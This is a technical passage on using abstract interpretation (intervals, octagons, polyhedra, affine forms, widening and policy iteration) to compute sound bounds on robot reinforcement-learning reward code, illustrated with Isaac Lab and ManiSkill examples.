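| Tracking term | [0, 2] | no clip |
| Energy term | [−400, 0] | no clip |
| Total | [−395, 7] | [−10, 7] |

Two of the terms are faulty, although the final bound, [−10, 7], looks unremarkable. The height term is always 5, so it gives the agent no reason to raise or lower its body. The energy term is so large that the reward is −10 at any torque above about 41, however well the robot tracks its target. If the robot needs more torque than that just to stand, every step earns −10 and the agent learns nothing from the reward. The bound is still sound in that case, because the analysis allowed smaller torques.

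Without the torque limit, the energy term would have no lower bound and the range before the clip would be (−∞, 7], but the range after the clip would still be [−10, 7]. A clip at zero, as in LeggedGym-Ex, would give [0, 7] with or without the limit, and the reward would be 0 at any torque above about 26.5. If a clip only limits the reward from below, an infinite upper bound will still appear in the range after the clip.

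An analyser for reward code should therefore report a range for each term and for the total before the outer clip, as well as the final reward bound. A term whose range is a single point is constant, and one whose range is infinite or very wide may be missing a limit or have a badly chosen weight. If a term has its own clip or minimum, the analyser should report its range before and after that operation. For example, the height term has a range of [10, 50] before the minimum caps it at 5, so its final value is always 5.

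Some frameworks already divide the reward into suitable terms. In mjlab, a robot-learning library, programmers register each term with a name and a weight, and a manager adds the terms up, as mjlab's *Rewards* describes. LeggedGym-Ex records a running sum for each term before it clips the total. Those records cover only the states visited during training, whereas computed ranges would cover every allowed input.

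Adding the ranges of the separate terms ignores any relation between the terms, such as the one between the two distances in the progress reward, so the result can't replace a range for the total. The analyser should compute the total's range from the code, using whatever relations its domain can keep.

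## Products, norms and exponentials in robot rewards

Most robot rewards contain nonlinear arithmetic, such as squared errors, products of two measurements and exponentials. How much precision the analysis loses on these depends mainly on whether the quantities in a term are related. Interval bounds can be exact even for a highly nonlinear formula if its quantities vary independently, but they can be several times too wide if a constraint relates those quantities. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, part of a framework for training simulated robots, has examples of both cases. Ranges without a named source are again hand calculations.

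### A tracking reward with an exact bound

One of the terms in Isaac Lab rewards a robot for matching a commanded horizontal velocity. With shorter names, it amounts to this:

```
error = (cmd_x - vel_x)**2 + (cmd_y - vel_y)**2
r = exp(-error / std**2)
```

The constant `std` sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If the commands and velocities can be any numbers, the squares and their sum lie in [0, +∞), and dividing by a positive constant and negating gives (−∞, 0]. The exponential function is increasing, so its transfer function needs only the two endpoints, and the reward bound is [0, 1]. This bound requires no assumptions about the robot, whereas the pendulum's required a speed limit from outside the reward line.

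The reward is always above 0 in real arithmetic, but it can round to 0 in single precision. This happens, for example, when `std` is 0.5 and the velocity error is 6 metres per second, which gives exp(−144).

An exponential can turn loose bounds on its input into much looser bounds on its output. Suppose each velocity difference lies in [−3, 3] and the code writes the squares as products. Because of the dependency problem, interval analysis bounds each product by [−9, 9] and their sum, the error, by [−18, 18]. With `std` at 0.5, the upper bound on the reward becomes exp(72), or about 1.9 × 10³¹. Isaac Lab calls a squaring function, so an analyser with a rule for that function avoids the problem.

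Another term returns 1 − tanh(distance/std), where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the distance grows. Interval analysis bounds the term to [0, 1]. The comment in the source code gives the range as [0, 1), but the term equals 1 when the robot is exactly at its target.

The squared penalties in the same file have no such limit. If a reward combines two velocity-tracking terms, weighted 1 and 0.5, with a penalty on squared joint velocities, its upper bound is 1.5. Its lower bound is −∞ unless the analysis has bounds on the joint velocities.

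### Uprightness and the lost unit length

Simulators usually store a robot's orientation as a unit quaternion, four numbers w, x, y and z whose squares add up to 1. The expression

u = 1 − 2(x² + y²)

is the cosine of the robot's tilt. It equals 1 when the robot is upright, 0 when it lies on its side and −1 when it is upside down. The formula appears twice in the rotation functions of Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.utils.math*, once for converting quaternions to angles and once for converting them to matrices.

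Each component lies in [−1, 1], so each square lies in [0, 1]. Interval analysis then puts x² + y² in [0, 2] and u in [−3, 1]. The true range of u is [−1, 1], because x² + y² can't exceed 1. The interval bound is looser because it allows x and y to both equal 1, which is impossible in a unit quaternion. The code in Isaac Lab writes the squares as products, so an analyser that applies the plain multiplication rule returns an even wider range for u, [−3, 5].

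The interval bound is even worse for the matrix version, which replaces the factor 2 with 2 divided by the sum of all four squares. This makes the formula correct for any nonzero quaternion, but the computed range of the sum includes 0, so the usual division rule returns top and u has no bound.

Treating the squares as separate variables, p = x² and s = y², solves the problem for the simpler formula. The analyser adds the constraints p ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and p + s ≤ 1, and the expression becomes u = 1 − 2p − 2s, which is linear. The allowed values of p and s form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where u equals 1, −1 and −1 respectively. The range is therefore exactly [−1, 1]. An octagon can represent these constraints, but the analysis needs a precise assignment rule to use them.

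The analyst still has to supply the constraint p + s ≤ 1, because the formula does not imply it. The normalisation function in Isaac Lab divides a vector by its length, or by 10⁻⁹ if the length is smaller than that, so the result is never longer than 1, apart from rounding errors. If rounding can raise the sum of squares to 1.000001, the lower bound on u becomes −1.000002.

Expressions that multiply different components need additional constraints. The sine of the pitch angle is 2(wy − zx), for which intervals give [−4, 4]. Since (a − b)² and (a + b)² are never negative, 2ab lies between −(a² + b²) and a² + b². Applying this to both products gives

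|2(wy − zx)| ≤ w² + y² + z² + x² ≤ 1.

Each of these inequalities relates a product to two squares, so an analyser that treats all three as variables needs polyhedra to store it.

Whether the loose bound on u matters depends on how the reward code uses u. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* passes the torso's uprightness to a tolerance function. The function returns 1 when uprightness is at least 0.9, falls linearly to 0 at −1, and stays at 0 below that. It maps the intervals [−1, 1], [−3, 1] and [−3, 5] to the same range, [0, 1].

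The flatness penalty in Isaac Lab has no such safeguard. It adds the squares of the two horizontal components of the gravity vector, measured in the robot's frame. If that vector has length 1, the sum's true range is [0, 1], but interval analysis gives [0, 2]. With a weight of −5, interval analysis would bound the penalty at 10, although it can't exceed 5. The penalty is also 0 when the robot is upside down, which neither range shows.

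### Replacing a product by a linear expression

Octagons and polyhedra store only linear constraints, so an analyser has to approximate a product before it can use them. Linearisation, which cancelled the temperature in an earlier example, also does this. It turns an expression into an interval affine form,

[a₀, b₀] + [a₁, b₁]·v₁ + … + [aₙ, bₙ]·vₙ,

where v₁ to vₙ are program variables and each coefficient may take any value in its interval. Miné builds the form from the inside of the expression outwards. A variable v becomes [1, 1]·v, and sums and differences combine the coefficients of each variable. For a product, the analyser replaces one factor by its interval and multiplies the other factor's coefficients by that interval. For a quotient, it replaces the divisor.

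Consider a reward that multiplies a robot's speed by its alignment with the goal direction, a cosine in [−1, 1], and then subtracts the speed:

```
t = align * speed
r = t - speed
```

The true reward is never positive. If speed is at least 0 and has no upper limit, interval analysis finds no bounds on t or r. Linearisation replaces the product with [−1, 1]·speed, so an octagon can record that t lies between −speed and speed, as Miné shows for the same kind of product in *Abstracting Non-Linear Programs* (2013). With an exact rule for the second assignment, octagon analysis then bounds r by (−∞, 0], which is tight. If speed is also at most 3, octagon analysis gives [−6, 0] for r, while interval analysis gives [−6, 3].

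The result can depend on which factor the analyser replaces. Miné uses linear interpolation as an example. In a reward, this could be a blend of two terms y and z with a weight x:

r = x·y − x·z + z.

Let x lie in [0, 1], y in [0, 0.1] and z in [0, 0.2]. The value of x·y − x·z + z is always between y and z, so its true range is [0, 0.2]. Plain interval analysis gives [−0.2, 0.3]. Replacing x with its interval in both products gives [0, 1]·y + [0, 1]·z, whose range is [0, 0.3]. Replacing y and z in the products instead gives [−0.2, 0.3], the same as plain interval analysis.

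Trying every choice takes time exponential in the number of multiplications, so Miné describes several faster strategies. One replaces the factor whose interval is narrower, which here means replacing y and z and gains nothing. Another keeps variables that occur elsewhere in the expression where possible, so that they can cancel, but it may also result in replacing y and z. A third replaces the smallest set of variables that leaves all remaining terms with the same degree, which here means replacing x, the correct choice.

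None of these strategies finds the upper bound of 0.2, but the exact range is easy to compute for this formula. With any two of the variables fixed, r is a linear function of the third, so its extreme values lie at corners of the box. Evaluating r at the eight corners gives [0, 0.2], but with 20 inputs there would be more than a million corners to check.

Polyhedra need one more approximation, because their constraints can't have intervals as coefficients. Miné replaces each interval coefficient with its midpoint and moves the remaining uncertainty into the constant. Suppose r = x·y, with x in [0, 1] and y in [0, 10]. Then [0, 1]·y becomes 0.5·y + [−5, 5], so the polyhedron allows r to be as low as −5. An octagon that uses the interval coefficient directly gives 0 ≤ r ≤ y. A polyhedron can also represent that constraint, but this conversion doesn't produce it.

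Miné handles rounding errors in the same framework, modelling a floating-point sum by giving each variable an interval coefficient slightly wider than [1, 1] and adding a tiny interval as the constant. The relational domain then works on ordinary real numbers and still covers every value the floating-point code can produce. Linearisation can still lose precision on division. For x ≥ 1, x/x always equals 1, but the method turns it into [0, 1]·x, which has no upper bound.

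### One product, several methods

Suppose a reward encourages a robot to share effort evenly between its two legs. If the left leg does a fraction x of the work, the reward is x(1 − x), which peaks at 0.25 when x is one half. Interval analysis bounds x and 1 − x independently, each by [0, 1], so it returns an upper bound of 1, as if each leg could do all the work at the same time.

Affine forms preserve the dependence between the factors. An affine form represents a quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, unknowns that range over [−1, 1]. Here x = 0.5 + 0.5ε and 1 − x = 0.5 − 0.5ε, with the same ε in both. Sums and differences are exact, so adding the two forms gives exactly 1. The two forms allow only pairs of values on the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), while intervals allow the whole square. In general, affine forms with shared symbols describe a zonotope, a convex shape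 symmetric about its centre.

Multiplying the two forms gives 0.25 − 0.25ε². An affine form can't contain a square, so the standard multiplication rule replaces −0.25ε² with 0.25ε′, where ε′ is a new symbol in [−1, 1]. The resulting range, [0, 0.5], is too wide because the rule treats the two copies of ε in ε² as unrelated. A rule that used ε² ≥ 0 would give the exact range, [0, 0.25].

Octagons can also give the upper bound 0.5 if the code stores 1 − x in a variable y. Linearising x·y both ways gives r ≤ x and r ≤ y, and adding these gives 2r ≤ x + y = 1, so r ≤ 0.5.

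Miné points out that linearisation relates the program's own variables, while affine arithmetic relates artificial symbols. His method can therefore handle joins and loops and pass its results to relational domains, which basic affine arithmetic can't do. Later zonotope domains do have joins, but these are approximate because the smallest zonotope covering two others may not be unique.

Mean-value and Taylor forms use derivatives instead. If c is the midpoint of an interval X, the mean-value form bounds f over X by

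f(c) + f′(X)·(X − c),

where f′(X) is an interval containing every slope of f on X. For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], the value at the midpoint is 0.25 and the slope 1 − 2x lies in [−1, 1]. The bound is 0.25 + [−1, 1]·[−0.5, 0.5], or [−0.25, 0.75]. Its lower end is worse than the plain interval result, so an analyser should compute both and keep the tighter bound at each end.

A second-order Taylor form uses the slope at c and an interval for the second derivative:

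f(c) + f′(c)·(X − c) + ½·f″(X)·(X − c)².

At c = 0.5 the slope is 0 and the second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the form becomes 0.25 − (x − 0.5)². Here x occurs only once, so interval arithmetic returns the exact range, [0, 0.25]. The same form works for non-polynomial functions if the analyser can bound their derivatives. Clips and branches complicate this because the slope jumps where the code switches between formulas.

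### Splitting the inputs

Any of these methods gets better if the analyser divides the inputs into small pieces, bounds each piece separately and combines the results. Suppose it cuts [0, 1] into n equal pieces, with n even. On a piece from a to a + 1/n, intervals bound x(1 − x) by (a + 1/n)(1 − a). The worst pieces are the two that meet at one half. For the one on the right, a = 0.5, which gives

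(0.5 + 1/n) · 0.5 = 0.25 + 1/(2n).

The table shows the upper bound from each method.

| Pieces | Intervals | Mean-value form | Affine form | Second-order Taylor form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2575 | 0.255 | 0.2525 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.250075 | 0.25005 | 0.250025 |

Using ten times as many pieces makes the interval error ten times smaller and the errors of the mean-value and affine forms a hundred times smaller. The Taylor form gets worse when the interval is first cut in two. On [0, 0.5] the slope at the midpoint is 0.5 instead of 0, so the variable occurs in two terms and the dependency problem returns.

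The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Getting within 0.01 of the maximum of x(1 − x) takes 50 pieces with intervals and 8 with affine forms. A term with four inputs that each needed this many pieces would require 6.25 million boxes with intervals and 4,096 with affine forms. With twelve inputs, one for each joint of a typical four-legged robot, the counts would be about 2.4 × 10²⁰ and 6.9 × 10¹⁰. At a million boxes per second, the affine analysis would take 19 hours and the interval analysis more than seven million years.

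The analyser needs that many pieces only when all the inputs interact. If the reward adds twelve separate terms of the form x(1 − x), the analyser can split each input on its own and add the ranges, which takes 600 pieces for intervals and 96 for affine forms. It can also stop splitting a piece once its bound is low enough. For example, the piece [0, 0.25] has an interval upper bound of 0.25, so splitting it further can't lower the overall upper bound.

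Splitting the input ranges is less effective than adding the missing constraint. If the analyser divides x and y in the uprightness formula into 20 pieces each over [−1, 1] and discards every box that lies entirely outside the unit circle, the remaining boxes give a range of [−1.6, 1]. With 200 pieces each, or 40,000 boxes before discarding, the lower bound is still about −1.06. The constraint p + s ≤ 1 gives a lower bound of exactly −1 without any splitting. Affine forms don't help either, because x and y start with separate noise symbols and nothing in the forms limits the sum of their squares to 1.

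### When the octagon has the relation but the product ignores it

An analyser can also have the right constraint and fail to use it. Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation*, give an example with integer variables, starting from x = −4, y = 4 and z = 0:

```
while x < 4:
    z = -x * y
    x = x + 1
    y = y - 1
```

Since x + y = 0 at the start of every pass, z equals x² and can never be negative. Octagon analysis finds this relation, but the product isn't linear, so the standard analysis computes it from the separate ranges, [−4, 3] for x and [−3, 4] for y. This gives [−12, 16] for z instead of [0, 16]. The value −12 comes from combining x = −4 with y = −3, which lies outside the octagon.

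Baldan and colleagues fix this by splitting once at x = 0. When x lies in [−4, 0], the octagon implies that y lies in [0, 4], so z lies in [0, 16]. When x lies in [0, 3], y lies in [−3, 0], so z lies in [0, 9]. The union of the two ranges for z is [0, 16], which is exact.

The same split does not help with intervals alone. Without the relation between x and y, restricting x leaves y in [−4, 4], and the two halves give [−16, 16] and [−12, 12]. The split does help intervals when the code contains x·x, because both factors are the same variable and change sign together. The octagon analysis could also replace y with −x before multiplying, which turns the product into −x².

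A split is sound only if the pieces cover every allowed value. Baldan and colleagues give the example of an analysis that tracks only signs. The squares of negative and positive numbers are all positive, but these two cases don't prove that every square is positive, because they omit 0. Checking whether an arbitrary collection of boxes fills a larger box is coNP-complete when the number of variables can grow, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Baldan and colleagues avoid this check by splitting along a constraint that the domain can express, for example into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.

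Splitting into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 would also be valid for integers, but not for reward code over continuous state, because it leaves out values such as 0.5. Anyone adapting an integer analyser to robot rewards would need to check its splits for such gaps.

### Searching for better bounds on quadratic assignments

AbsEvolve, which tightens octagon bounds by adjusting multipliers, also handles assignments whose right-hand side is quadratic. The extra step in the construction by Gomber and colleagues is to divide a linear term between two simpler expressions and bound each separately. For the effort-sharing reward, this means writing

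x − x² = (t·x − x²) + (1 − t)·x.

For t between 0 and 1, the first part is at most t²/4 on [0, 1] and the second is at most 1 − t. These bounds add up to (1 − t/2)², which falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0.5625 at t = 0.5 and to the exact bound of 0.25 at t = 1. Every choice of t gives a sound bound, as with the multipliers, and the gradient search adjusts both t and the multipliers.

In the quadratic case, unlike the linear one, no choice of multipliers is guaranteed to give the best bound. In the octagon example above, the method can use x + y = 0 by adding a multiple m(x + y) to −x·y and taking the minimum over the box. The sum equals −12 − 7m at the corner (−4, −3) and −12 + 7m at (3, 4). At least one of these values is at most −12 for any m, so no multiplier for this relation can improve on the interval result. Splitting at x = 0 does improve on it because it removes both corners.

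Gomber and colleagues ran the extended method on their benchmark programs with up to five gradient steps per operation. The table shows how many of the computed sets of constraints were strictly tighter than ELINA's.

| Domain | Program points | Tighter, linear assignments only | Tighter, with quadratic assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones | 237 | 121 | 135 |
| Octagons | 237 | 59 | 113 |
| Polyhedra | 195 | not applicable | 45 |

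Octagons gained the most from the extension, with nearly twice as many improvements as before. The method improved 23% of the results for polyhedra, which already represent linear assignments exactly. It used the default search for polyhedra, which covers only bounds on single variables and on differences between two variables, so a richer set of expressions might have improved more results.

These experiments had no ground truth, because Gomber and colleagues don't consider Gurobi, their reference in the linear case, sound for nonlinear problems, and Symba, the other solver they had used, supports only linear arithmetic. They could therefore count improvements over ELINA but not measure how far the results remained from the best bounds. In zones and octagons, the fourth gradient step changed nothing but the fifth brought further improvements, so a search that appears to have stalled may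 still improve.

The analyses took between 70 and 170 seconds, compared with about 20 for ELINA. Gomber and colleagues attribute roughly half of the extra time to converting data between ELINA's format and the one used for the gradient search. AbsEvolve doesn't cover exponentials, but it can bound the quadratic error inside an exponential, and applying the endpoint rule to that bound gives the range of the reward.

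## Rewards computed by loops: widening and its repairs

In code without loops, an analyser processes each operation once. A loop can run many times, so the analyser needs a description that holds at the start of every pass. Consider a penalty summed over the 12 joints of a four-legged robot, with each joint's penalty in [0, 1]:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < 12:
    total = total + penalty[i]
    i = i + 1
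r = -total
```

The true range of the reward is [−12, 0]. As before, figures without a named source are hand calculations.

The analyser starts with a description of the state before the loop, where both variables are 0. It runs the loop body on this description and joins the result with the previous description, which gives [0, 1] for both variables. Repeating this gives [0, 2], then [0, 3], and so on. The description is stable when a pass adds nothing new. It then covers every execution by induction, because it contains the initial state, and if it contains the state at the start of one pass, it contains the state at the start of the next.

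The range of `i` stabilises at [0, 12], because the guard limits `i` to 11 before the last increment. Nothing limits `total` in the same way. Intervals don't record that a large `total` goes with a large `i`, so the analyser keeps adding penalties after the twelfth pass, and the upper bound on `total` rises to 13, then 14, and so on without limit.

### Widening and narrowing

Widening extrapolates the bounds so that the analysis terminates. Standard interval widening keeps each bound that a pass leaves unchanged and replaces each bound that has moved outwards with −∞ or +∞. The first pass moves the upper bounds of `i` and `total` from 0 to 1, so widening gives both variables the range [0, +∞). Another pass adds nothing, so these ranges are stable.

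Miné requires that the result of a widening cover both descriptions being combined, and that repeated widening stop changing the description after finitely many steps. Interval widening meets the second condition because a bound that has reached infinity can't move again. A program with n variables has 2n bounds, so at most 2n widening steps can change anything. The same argument works for octagons, which also have a fixed number of bounds.

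After widening, narrowing can recover finite bounds. The analyser runs the loop body once more from the stable description, joins the result with the initial state, and replaces infinite bounds with the new ones. In the example, the guard restricts i to [0, 11] and the increment gives [1, 12], so joining with the initial state gives i the range [0, 12]. This is sound because every state at the start of an iteration is either the initial state or the result of an earlier iteration. Narrowing ends because it replaces each infinite bound at most once. An analyser can stop narrowing early and keep a sound result, but it must continue widening until the description is stable.

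Narrowing does not help with `total`, because adding [0, 1] to [0, +∞) gives [0, +∞) again. The reward bound is therefore (−∞, 0].

Narrowing does work on a loop in the paper by Baldan and colleagues. The loop starts with x = −4 and z = 0. While x < 5, it sets z to x·x and then adds 1 to x. Widening leaves x in [−4, +∞) and z with no bounds. Narrowing recovers [−4, 5] for x and [−16, 16] for z, because each pass computes z afresh from a value of x that the guard has limited. A running total keeps its infinite bound, because each pass adds to the old value.

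### The joint penalty with richer domains

Octagons can relate `total` to the counter `i`. At the start, `total − i` is 0. Each pass through the loop adds at most 1 to `total` and exactly 1 to `i`, so the constraint `total − i ≤ 0` still holds. Widening keeps this constraint but drops the separate upper bounds on `total` and `i`. Narrowing then restores `i ≤ 12`. The loop exits only when `i` is at least 12, so `i = 12` on exit and `total` is at most 12.

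If each penalty can be as large as 4, octagon analysis fails. The first pass raises the upper bound on total − i from 0 to 3, so widening drops that bound. The relation total ≤ 4i stays true, but expressing it requires polyhedra because of the coefficient 4.

Widening for polyhedra drops the constraints that a pass violates. The simplest version would lose total ≤ 4i, because the initial constraints state only that both variables are 0. Cousot and Halbwachs designed a better version that also keeps a new constraint if it can replace an old one without changing the old polyhedron. When i = 0, total ≤ 4i is equivalent to total ≤ 0, so the analyser can swap one for the other. The new constraint also survives the next pass, which adds at most 4 to each side. After narrowing, the upper bound on the total is 48.

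| Method | Penalties up to 1 | Penalties up to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals with widening and narrowing | no upper bound | no upper bound |
| Octagons | 12 | no upper bound |
| Polyhedra | 12 | 48 |
| Intervals with the loop unrolled | 12 | 48 |

Polyhedra analysis also works when a loop both adds and subtracts. In Miné's example, x starts at 2, and each of ten passes either adds 2 or subtracts 3. The analysis finds that 2 − 3i ≤ x ≤ 2 + 2i after i passes and returns the exact final range, [−28, 22]. It takes three steps, and would take the same number for a thousand passes.

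Several details can spoil these results. If the analyser treats i as a real number and relaxes i < 12 to i ≤ 12, it allows a thirteenth pass, and the bounds become 13 and 52. The octagon upper bound becomes infinite if the code first stores the penalty in a variable p and the assignment rule computes total + p − i from separate ranges, because that rule loses the relation on the second pass. Closure, which derives the tightest octagon constraints, can also interfere with widening. Miné gives a loop in which widening pushes one variable's bounds to infinity and closure restores finite bounds from the other variable. The bounds grow on each pass and the analysis never ends, so an analyser must not feed the closed octagon back into the next widening step.

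For 12 joints, unrolling is the simplest method. The analyser treats the loop as 12 copies of its body and keeps a separate description for each pass. After k passes, i is exactly k and the total lies in [0, k], or in [0, 4k] for the larger penalties. The guard is false after the twelfth pass, so the analysis stops without widening.

Unrolling can be more precise than polyhedra. If six joints have penalties up to 1 and six have penalties up to 4, unrolling gives the exact upper bound of 30. An analyser that describes all the penalties by the single range [0, 4] still gets 48. But the work grows with the number of passes, and unrolling the whole loop is impossible if that number has no known limit.

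### Counters, flags and first steps

A simulation loop often has no known limit on its number of steps, and reward code can store values from one step to the next. For example, a reward might count how many times a robot has reached a target and reset the count after 40. Miné analyses a loop of this form, in which each pass either leaves the counter unchanged or adds 1 to it, and a counter above 40 goes back to 0. The counter's true range is [0, 40], but widening gives [0, +∞).

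Narrowing can't repair this, because the path that leaves the counter unchanged preserves the infinite bound. For the same reason, it couldn't lower a finite bound that was too large. If the counter's range is [0, c] with c at least 40, another pass gives [0, c] again.

Widening with thresholds avoids the problem by trying a list of finite values before infinity. When an upper bound moves, the analyser raises it only to the next threshold and checks whether the description is stable. If 40 is on the list, the result is [0, 40]. If 40 is missing and the next value is 50, the result is [0, 50]. The list is finite, so the analysis still ends. Miné suggests taking thresholds from constants in the program, such as array sizes, or using powers of two. For reward code, the limits in clips and guards would be natural choices.

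A threshold at 0 helps with loops that count down. If `i` starts at 40 and falls by 1 on each iteration until the test `i != 0` fails, standard widening gives (−∞, 40]. Narrowing does not improve this, because negative numbers also pass the test. With the threshold, the result is [0, 40].

Delayed widening uses ordinary joins for the first few passes. Suppose a flag starts at 0, and the first simulation step sets it to 1 permanently. Standard widening pushes the upper bound to infinity because it rose from 0 to 1. If the analyser delays widening by one pass, the range is [0, 1] both before and after the next pass, so widening leaves it unchanged.

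Sometimes the analyser needs to keep the first pass separate. A progress reward, for example, needs the distance from the previous step, which doesn't exist on the first step:

```
if started == 0:
    prev = dist
    started = 1
r = prev - dist
prev = dist
```

Before the simulation starts, `started` is 0 and `prev` can be anything. Even when `dist` lies in [0, 10], interval analysis finds no bounds on the reward. The join at the loop head mixes the state before the first step with the later states, so the result includes states where `started` is 1 and `prev` is unknown. Unrolling the first pass removes this combination. On every later pass, `prev` lies in [0, 10] and the reward in [−10, 10].

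### A running average

Reward code may smooth a noisy measurement with a running average:

```
s = 0.9*s + 0.1*x
```

Let s start at 0 and x lie in [−1, 1]. After n steps, the true range of s is from −(1 − 0.9ⁿ) to 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If the number of steps is unknown, s can be arbitrarily close to −1 or 1, so [−1, 1] is the tightest closed interval that contains every possible value of s.

Plain iteration gives [−0.1, 0.1], [−0.19, 0.19], [−0.271, 0.271] and so on, but in exact arithmetic it never reaches [−1, 1]. Standard widening moves the bounds to −∞ and +∞ after the first pass, and narrowing can't recover finite bounds because multiplying an infinite bound by 0.9 leaves it infinite.

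Thresholds at powers of ten solve the problem. The first pass gives [−0.1, 0.1], which already lies on a threshold. The second gives [−0.19, 0.19], which the analyser widens to [−1, 1]. From there, the largest new value is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the interval is stable and the bound is tight. In general, the interval [−c, c] is stable whenever 0.9c + 0.1 ≤ c, which means c ≥ 1. Thresholds don't help with the joint penalty, which has no such c because each pass can add another 1 to the total whatever its current size.

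Rounding can change this result. The double-precision values for 0.9 and 0.1 are both slightly too large, so an analyser that rounds upwards gets a sum just above 1. It then rejects the threshold 1 and moves to 10, which is stable because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 = 9.1. Further passes without widening lower the bound to 9.1, then 8.29, and gradually towards 1, reaching about 1.05 after 50 passes. A threshold of 1.01 would have given a good bound immediately.

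The running average also shows that better information can lead to a worse bound. If an analyst assumes only that s starts in [−1, 1], the first pass gives [−1, 1] again, so standard widening changes nothing and the result is tight. With the more precise assumption that s starts at 0, the same analysis finds no bounds. *Max-Policy Iteration, Revisited* (Monniaux and Seidl, 2026) describes this behaviour as a form of brittleness and presents a method that avoids widening.

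### The discounted return as an equation

Training code can compute the discounted return by working backwards from the last reward:

```
G = 0
for r in reversed(rewards):
    G = r + 0.99*G
```

Let each reward lie in [−16.2736, 0], the pendulum's range for one step, and let the number of steps be unknown. The upper bound on G is 0. The lower bound starts at 0 and falls to −16.27, −32.38 and −48.33 in the first three passes. It approaches −1,627.36 but never reaches it.

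Standard widening gives (−∞, 0], and narrowing doesn't improve it. Thresholds at powers of ten give [−10,000, 0], because a lower bound of −1,000 isn't stable. This range is about six times as wide as it should be. Each further pass without widening removes 1% of the remaining excess, so the analyser would need about 900 passes to get within 1 of the limit.

Policy iteration finds the limit by solving an equation. Monniaux and Seidl write one equation for each bound, with a maximum wherever the analyser would join two descriptions and a minimum wherever a guard applies. For the return, the equation is

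x = max(0, 0.99x + 16.2736).

The 0 comes from the state before the loop, and the other expression from one pass of the loop. A policy chooses one expression from each maximum. The method solves the equation for that choice and then checks whether another expression is now larger. If so, it switches to that expression and solves again.

The first policy chooses 0, so x = 0. The other expression, 0.99x + 16.2736, then equals 16.2736, which is larger, so the method switches to it. Solving x = 0.99x + 16.2736 gives x = 16.2736/0.01 = 1,627.36. The alternative, 0, is smaller, so the method stops and returns [−1,627.36, 0].

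Monniaux and Seidl give an example that needs another switch. Leaving out an upper limit of 100, which doesn't affect the result, the equation is

x = max(1, 0.5x + 3, 0.75x + 2).

The method starts at x = 1, where the second expression is the largest, at 3.5. Solving x = 0.5x + 3 gives 6. At 6, the third expression equals 6.5, so the method switches again and solves x = 0.75x + 2, which gives 8. At 8, neither of the other expressions exceeds 8, so 8 is the answer.

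Every switch raises at least one bound and lowers none, so the method never returns to an earlier policy. It must end because there are only finitely many policies. For equations built from maxima, minima, sums and multiplication by non-negative constants, Monniaux and Seidl prove that the final bounds are the smallest solution, so no stable description of the same form is tighter.

Infinity also solves x = 0.99x + 16.2736, so it needs separate treatment. Monniaux and Seidl add a symbolic upper limit M, an arbitrarily large number, and take the minimum of M and the loop expression. When x = M, the loop expression equals 0.99M + 16.2736, which is below M once M is large enough, so the method discards M and solves for the finite value. Without discounting, the loop expression is M + 16.2736, which is always above M. The method therefore keeps M and correctly reports that the total reward has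 no lower bound when the number of steps is unknown.

The formula for a geometric series also gives −1,627.36. Policy iteration derives this bound from the code without anyone recognising the series, and it also works when the loop contains branches or guards. The answer can be checked with one substitution: 0.99 × 1,627.36 + 16.2736 = 1,627.36.

Policy iteration also handles loops on which narrowing fails. In one example by Monniaux and Seidl, each pass through the loop either leaves a counter unchanged, or adds 1 if the counter is below N and halves it otherwise. Widening gives an infinite upper bound, and narrowing can't lower it because of the path that leaves the counter unchanged. Policy iteration returns the bound N. It never selects the unchanged path, because that path never gives a larger value than the current one.

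But policy iteration can't overcome the limits of the domain. With intervals, the equation for the joint total is x = max(0, x + 1), which has no finite solution. Monniaux and Seidl extend the method to octagons and templates, but their octagon version covers only assignments with at most one variable on the right-hand side, with a coefficient of 1 or −1.

One experiment compared several ways of solving the simplified equations on 3,800 randomly generated systems with between 200 and 3,999 unknowns. Iterating downwards from a high value in floating point was about 31 times faster than linear programming. The iteration must end because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers. Linear programming sometimes failed to finish because rounding errors made it cycle between the same policies.

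The random systems may not resemble reward loops. Iteration is also a poor choice when the discount factor is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, halving the distance to the limit takes 69 passes, so reaching full double precision would take several thousand, while solving the equation directly takes one division.

### When no box is stable

For some loops, the values stay bounded but no finite box is stable. Miné gives an example based on real control code, in which an output Y follows an input X in [−128, 128] but can move by at most D per pass, with D in [0, 16]. A robot controller might limit changes in its motor commands in the same way. Y never moves past X, so its true range is also [−128, 128]. Intervals can't relate Y to X, so the computed range grows by 16 in each direction on every pass, and no threshold or narrowing step can give a finite bound.

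Polyhedra analysis returns the exact range. Octagon analysis returns the smallest threshold that is at least 144, because it can't represent every relation in the code exactly. If the reward is −Y², polyhedra give a lower bound of −16,384. Octagons give −20,736 if 144 is a threshold, and −1,000,000 if the only thresholds are powers of ten.

Second-order filters are harder. They compute each output from the two previous outputs and a new input, for example to smooth a sensor signal:

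```
y = 1.6*y1 - 0.8*y2 + x
y2 = y1
y1 = y
```

Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let both stored values start at 0. Adding up the largest possible effects of all past inputs shows that y stays within about 14.1 of zero. But if y1 ranges over an interval, the term 1.6·y1 alone makes the interval for y at least 1.6 times as wide, so no finite box that gives y1 a nonzero width can be stable.

Unrolling doesn't help either. The two previous outputs are closely related, but interval analysis doesn't track that relation, so it combines the largest y1 with the smallest y2. The bound roughly doubles on each pass and reaches about 1.3 × 10⁶⁰ after 200 steps. A box can be stable when the coefficients are smaller. With 0.5 and 0.3, for example, the interval [−5, 5] is stable because 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 1 = 5.

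An ellipse fits the first filter much better. Define

Q = y1² − 1.6·y1·y2 + 0.8·y2².

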